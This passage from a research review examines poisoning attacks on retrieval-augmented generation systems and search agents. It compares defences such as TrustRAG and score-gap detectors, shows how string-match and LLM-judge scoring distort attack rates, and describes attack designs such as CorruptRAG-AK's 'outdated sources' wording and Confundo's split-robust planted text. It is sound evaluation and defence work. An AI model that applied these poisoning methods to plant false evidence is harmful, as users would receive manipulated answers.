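On HotpotQA, TrustRAG does no better than having no defence when scored by string match, but it cuts successful attacks from 35 to 11 when scored by the judge. On Natural Questions, it does worse than KeywordAgg by string match but better by the judge's count. The uncertain cases can't reverse either result. Even if every uncertain TrustRAG answer counted as a successful attack and no uncertain KeywordAgg answer did, TrustRAG would still have fewer successful attacks on both datasets (21 against 34 on HotpotQA, and 18 against 20 on Natural Questions).

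The prompt control, which told the model to be careful, raised the attack rate by both measures. On HotpotQA, endorsed target answers rose from 35 to 61.

People then read the 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string-match result. TrustRAG appeared to prevent a successful attack in 20 pairs and to cause one in the other 20. The readers confirmed that it prevented 16 attacks but caused only 6. In the other 14 pairs where it appeared to cause one, the defended answer named the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of questions, which leaves plenty of room to mention an answer without endorsing it.

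The human check found a net improvement of 10 questions, while the judge's counts differ by 24, but the two figures cover different cases. For this check, the reviewers didn't read the pairs of answers to another 40 questions, where the target appeared both with and without TrustRAG. Some of those answers may have changed from adopting the target to rejecting it.

Very short targets cause a different error. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that string matching for the target "no" counts "I do not know" as a success. String matching also counted a success in an example from *PoisonedRAG* (2024) where the model named the target, John Williams, as the answer in an alternate universe.

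Changing the scorer does not always matter this much. *PoisonedRAG* found only a minor gap between string matching and human evaluation. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), switching to an LLM judge changed the rates but not the ranking of the defences. The ranking is probably least stable when one defence makes the model discuss the answers it rejects and another does not.

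Studies that use judges also agree to some extent. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the search returns the planted passage and a judge finds that the response endorses the target. They report a 33% success rate for PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA without a defence, which is close to Dahal and Xiong's judged 35% and far below the 60% by string match. Zhao and colleagues used a slightly newer Llama model and a different judge, so the similarity may be partly luck.

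### Mistakes by the judge

Dahal and Xiong checked their judge against blinded human labels on 100 outputs, chosen to include many disputed cases. Of the 95 outputs with a defined target, the judge was uncertain about 26 and matched the human labels on 64 of the other 69. It did worse at deciding whether an answer was correct, matching the human labels on 50 of the 68 cases it decided.

Because of that weakness, it is unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On 200 new HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge could not decide whether 147 answers were correct with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without a defence. A defence can lower the attack rate by making answers vague, and these results don't rule that out for TrustRAG.

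A judge's overall accuracy can also be misleading. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labelled 100 attacked answers from each of three datasets, and the paper compared their majority verdict with an LLM judge's:

| Dataset | Successes according to people | Successes according to the judge | Agreement | Real failures that the judge counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73 | 71 | 96% | 1 of 27 |
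| HotpotQA | 75 | 78 | 93% | 5 of 25 |
| MS MARCO | 54 | 54 | 96% | 2 of 46 |

The judge's totals are close to the human ones, but on HotpotQA it counted 5 of the 25 failed attacks as successes. This changed the measured rate little because most attacks had succeeded, and the judge counted 73 of those 75 correctly. If a strong defence cut the true rate to 10% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90, or about 28%. Twenty-five failures are too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, but the example shows why checking the judge on undefended answers may not be enough when it is used to score defended ones.

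Chouldechova and colleagues show that errors in judging whether an attack succeeded can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

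### One planted passage or five

Some defences look for an unusual pattern in the search scores and refuse to answer if they find one. Dahal and Xiong tested two such detectors, one based on the gaps between scores and the other on their spread, both set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary questions. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the target. With five planted passages per question, neither detector caught any of the 96 such cases.

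A single planted passage written to match the question scores far above the four real passages retrieved with it, and the gap detector looks for that difference. When five passages were planted, they filled all five places on every HotpotQA question, so none stood out and the detector failed. It also failed with Mistral-7B as the answering model, catching 78 of 80 cases with one planted passage but none of 100 with five.

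TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern. Measured by string match, its net reduction on HotpotQA was 0 with one planted passage and 64 points with five. TrustRAG would therefore look worse than the detectors in a test with one passage and better in a test with five.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested another kind of detector, which measures how much of the model's attention goes to each passage. They always gave the model two planted passages and three real ones directly, so exposure was 100% by design. The detector worked well on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, even when the attack failed to change the answer. But it relies partly on attention shifting from some passages to others, and this experiment did not cover the case where every passage is planted.

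Planting more passages may hardly affect whether the system finds one. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured search results alone, without generating answers. Each planted document contained the full query. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a search that combined two ranking methods gave these results:

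| Planted documents per query | Top ten includes a planted document | Top ten includes real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 54.7% |

The extra documents mainly pushed out real evidence. The number of queries targeted at once also mattered. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents for each of the 300 queries at once, the share with real evidence fell to 41.0%, partly because documents planted for one query turned up in searches for another. Both this test and the one that attacked one query at a time used five planted documents per query, but planted documents made up 22.45% of the collection in the first and 0.10% in the second.

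### HotpotQA and Natural Questions

With one planted passage and no defence, Dahal and Xiong measured string-match rates of 60% on HotpotQA and 64% on Natural Questions. Without an attack, the target already appeared in 17% of HotpotQA answers but only 2% of Natural Questions answers. Some HotpotQA questions compare two named things, so a correct answer may also name the wrong one. The target appeared only under attack in 46 HotpotQA answers and 62 Natural Questions answers.

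The defences also performed differently on the two benchmarks. KeywordAgg produced no net reduction in the attack rate on HotpotQA but lowered it by 22 points on Natural Questions. The gap detector caught nearly every case on HotpotQA but only 32 of 64 on Natural Questions.

HotpotQA's two-hop questions also allow attacks in which the planted passage works only in combination with a real one. In the lighthouse example, an outsider could plant "Ines Tarrow died in Dunhallow" without mentioning the lighthouse. Only a system that had also read P1 would be able to use that passage to answer the question.

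Dahal and Xiong tried this on 311 questions. The target appeared in 27 answers, but in 17 of those the planted passage was enough by itself, and only 7 required both passages. That number is low partly because the single search returned both passages for only 149 of the questions. An agent that looked up Tarrow's name and then searched for her death would be more likely to find both, so this attack might work better on agents.

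### From a single search to an agent

All of Dahal and Xiong's tests use systems that search once, so we cannot infer from their rates how often the same attacks would fool a search agent. Korn tested both kinds of system with the same model, GPT-5-mini, which allows a direct comparison. Besides the plain passages, Korn tested CorruptRAG-AK, an attack whose passages claim that many outdated sources give the wrong answer and that the latest data confirm the attacker's target answer. Each passage begins with the question, and searches returned the passage nearly every time.

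Among questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, the CorruptRAG-AK attack succeeded against the single-search system on 81.9% and against the agent on 43.8%. Both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack, so general ability does not explain the difference. The agent may have done better because it could look for other sources. When it was fooled, its wrong answers repeated the attack's language about outdated sources or latest data 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the single-search system.

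Korn also split CorruptRAG-AK's advantage over plain passages into a content effect and a retrieval effect. The content effect is the difference in success on questions where searches returned both kinds of passage, and the retrieval effect is the rest of the advantage.

| System | Total advantage | Retrieval effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 50.2 points | 18.0 | 32.2 |
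| Agent | 34.5 points | 4.3 | 30.2 |

For the agent, nearly all of the advantage came from more persuasive wording, so a defence that only made the planted passage harder to find might leave much of that problem in place.

The lower rate for agents may not hold for attacks designed to fool them. Korn planted one passage and did not adapt it to the agent. KidnapRAG succeeds partly by keeping the agent on a false line of reasoning through several steps, which a test with a single search cannot measure.

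### Reworded questions and split documents

Many attacks are designed for a user who asks the exact question the attacker expected and a system that stores the planted text in one piece. In practice, systems cut long documents into short chunks, which can separate the false claim from the words that help a search find it.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted text that could still produce the target answer when the question was reworded or the text was split. They rewarded text that resembled the question and made a stand-in model give the target answer, including when the question was reworded. To prepare for splitting, they also cut each text in two at a random point and scored the more effective half.

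The target system stored documents in chunks of 128 tokens and read the top three. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Harry Potter that were phrased as expected, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best earlier attack.

Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's rate by 7% and the earlier attacks' rates by a further 40% to 50%. The paper does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. AuthChain's rate would fall from 54% to about 4–14% if they are percentage points, or to about 27–32% if they are relative reductions. The paper also says that slight rewording can halve an attack's effectiveness, which suggests relative reductions.

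Hu and colleagues retrained Confundo without the part that prepares it for document processing. Its success rate with Llama fell from 88% to 59%, but searches still returned the planted text for 91% of questions, down from 100%. Most of the loss therefore came after retrieval, when the model read a fragment that no longer made the false claim convincingly, so measuring retrieval alone would not have detected it.

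The results also depend on chunk size. Larger chunks helped some earlier attacks and slightly weakened Confundo, whose short text makes up less of a large chunk. Hu and colleagues warn that developers who test their systems only with the earlier attacks could gain a false sense of security.

An attacker can get a document retrieved without the full question. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for each of 162 long SciFact queries. Documents containing two random words from the query, about a fifth of its useful words, reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, they did so for 89.5%.

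Search agents write their own queries, so an attack tuned to the user's exact question has to work on reworded queries. None of these tests measures how much the rewording protects an agent, but it means that attack rates from exact-question tests may not hold for agents.

### What a report needs

Measured success rates for the CorruptRAG-AK attack vary widely, even across studies that look alike. Three studies tested it with one planted passage on Natural Questions and the same search model. The original paper reported a success rate of 95%, according to Korn, who measured 83.0% for the single-search system. Zhao and colleagues measured 65.0%.

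| | Korn | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Passages read | 10 | 5 |
| Questions | 921 for which a search normally finds the right evidence | 100 from an earlier attack study |
| Success | The response gives the target and not the correct answer | The search returns the passage and the response endorses the target |
| 95% interval | 80.6% to 85.3% | About 55% to 74% |

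The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the studies differ in too many ways to say that one model is safer than the other. To make such a comparison possible, a report needs to give six things:

- The system's clean accuracy, and how often the target answer appears without an attack.
- Exposure, meaning how often the system retrieved the planted text. For an agent, this should cover every search and show whether the agent saw the false claim itself.
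- The eligible cases, with the counts needed to work out the rate for other choices. Korn also removed 229 questions because the target was a plausible correct answer, which would have made success impossible to judge. Closed-book results would show which of the remaining answers the model already knew.
- The planting budget: how many documents the attacker planted per question, how many questions the attacker targeted, and what share of the collection the planted documents made up.
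- The success rule, with examples of borderline answers and the scorer's error rates for each system, attack and defence.
- The uncertainty, including how many answers the judge could not classify.

The attack budget should also include the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study allowed its own method 392 responses per prompt but allowed the rival only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

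Many of these tests use only 100 questions, so a measured rate of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 69%. The uncertainty can be larger when questions are not independent. Dahal and Xiong resampled whole groups of ten questions to calculate the intervals for their defences, because the questions in each group shared planted passages. A measured rate of zero also needs an upper bound, like the one in the audit of saved trajectories.
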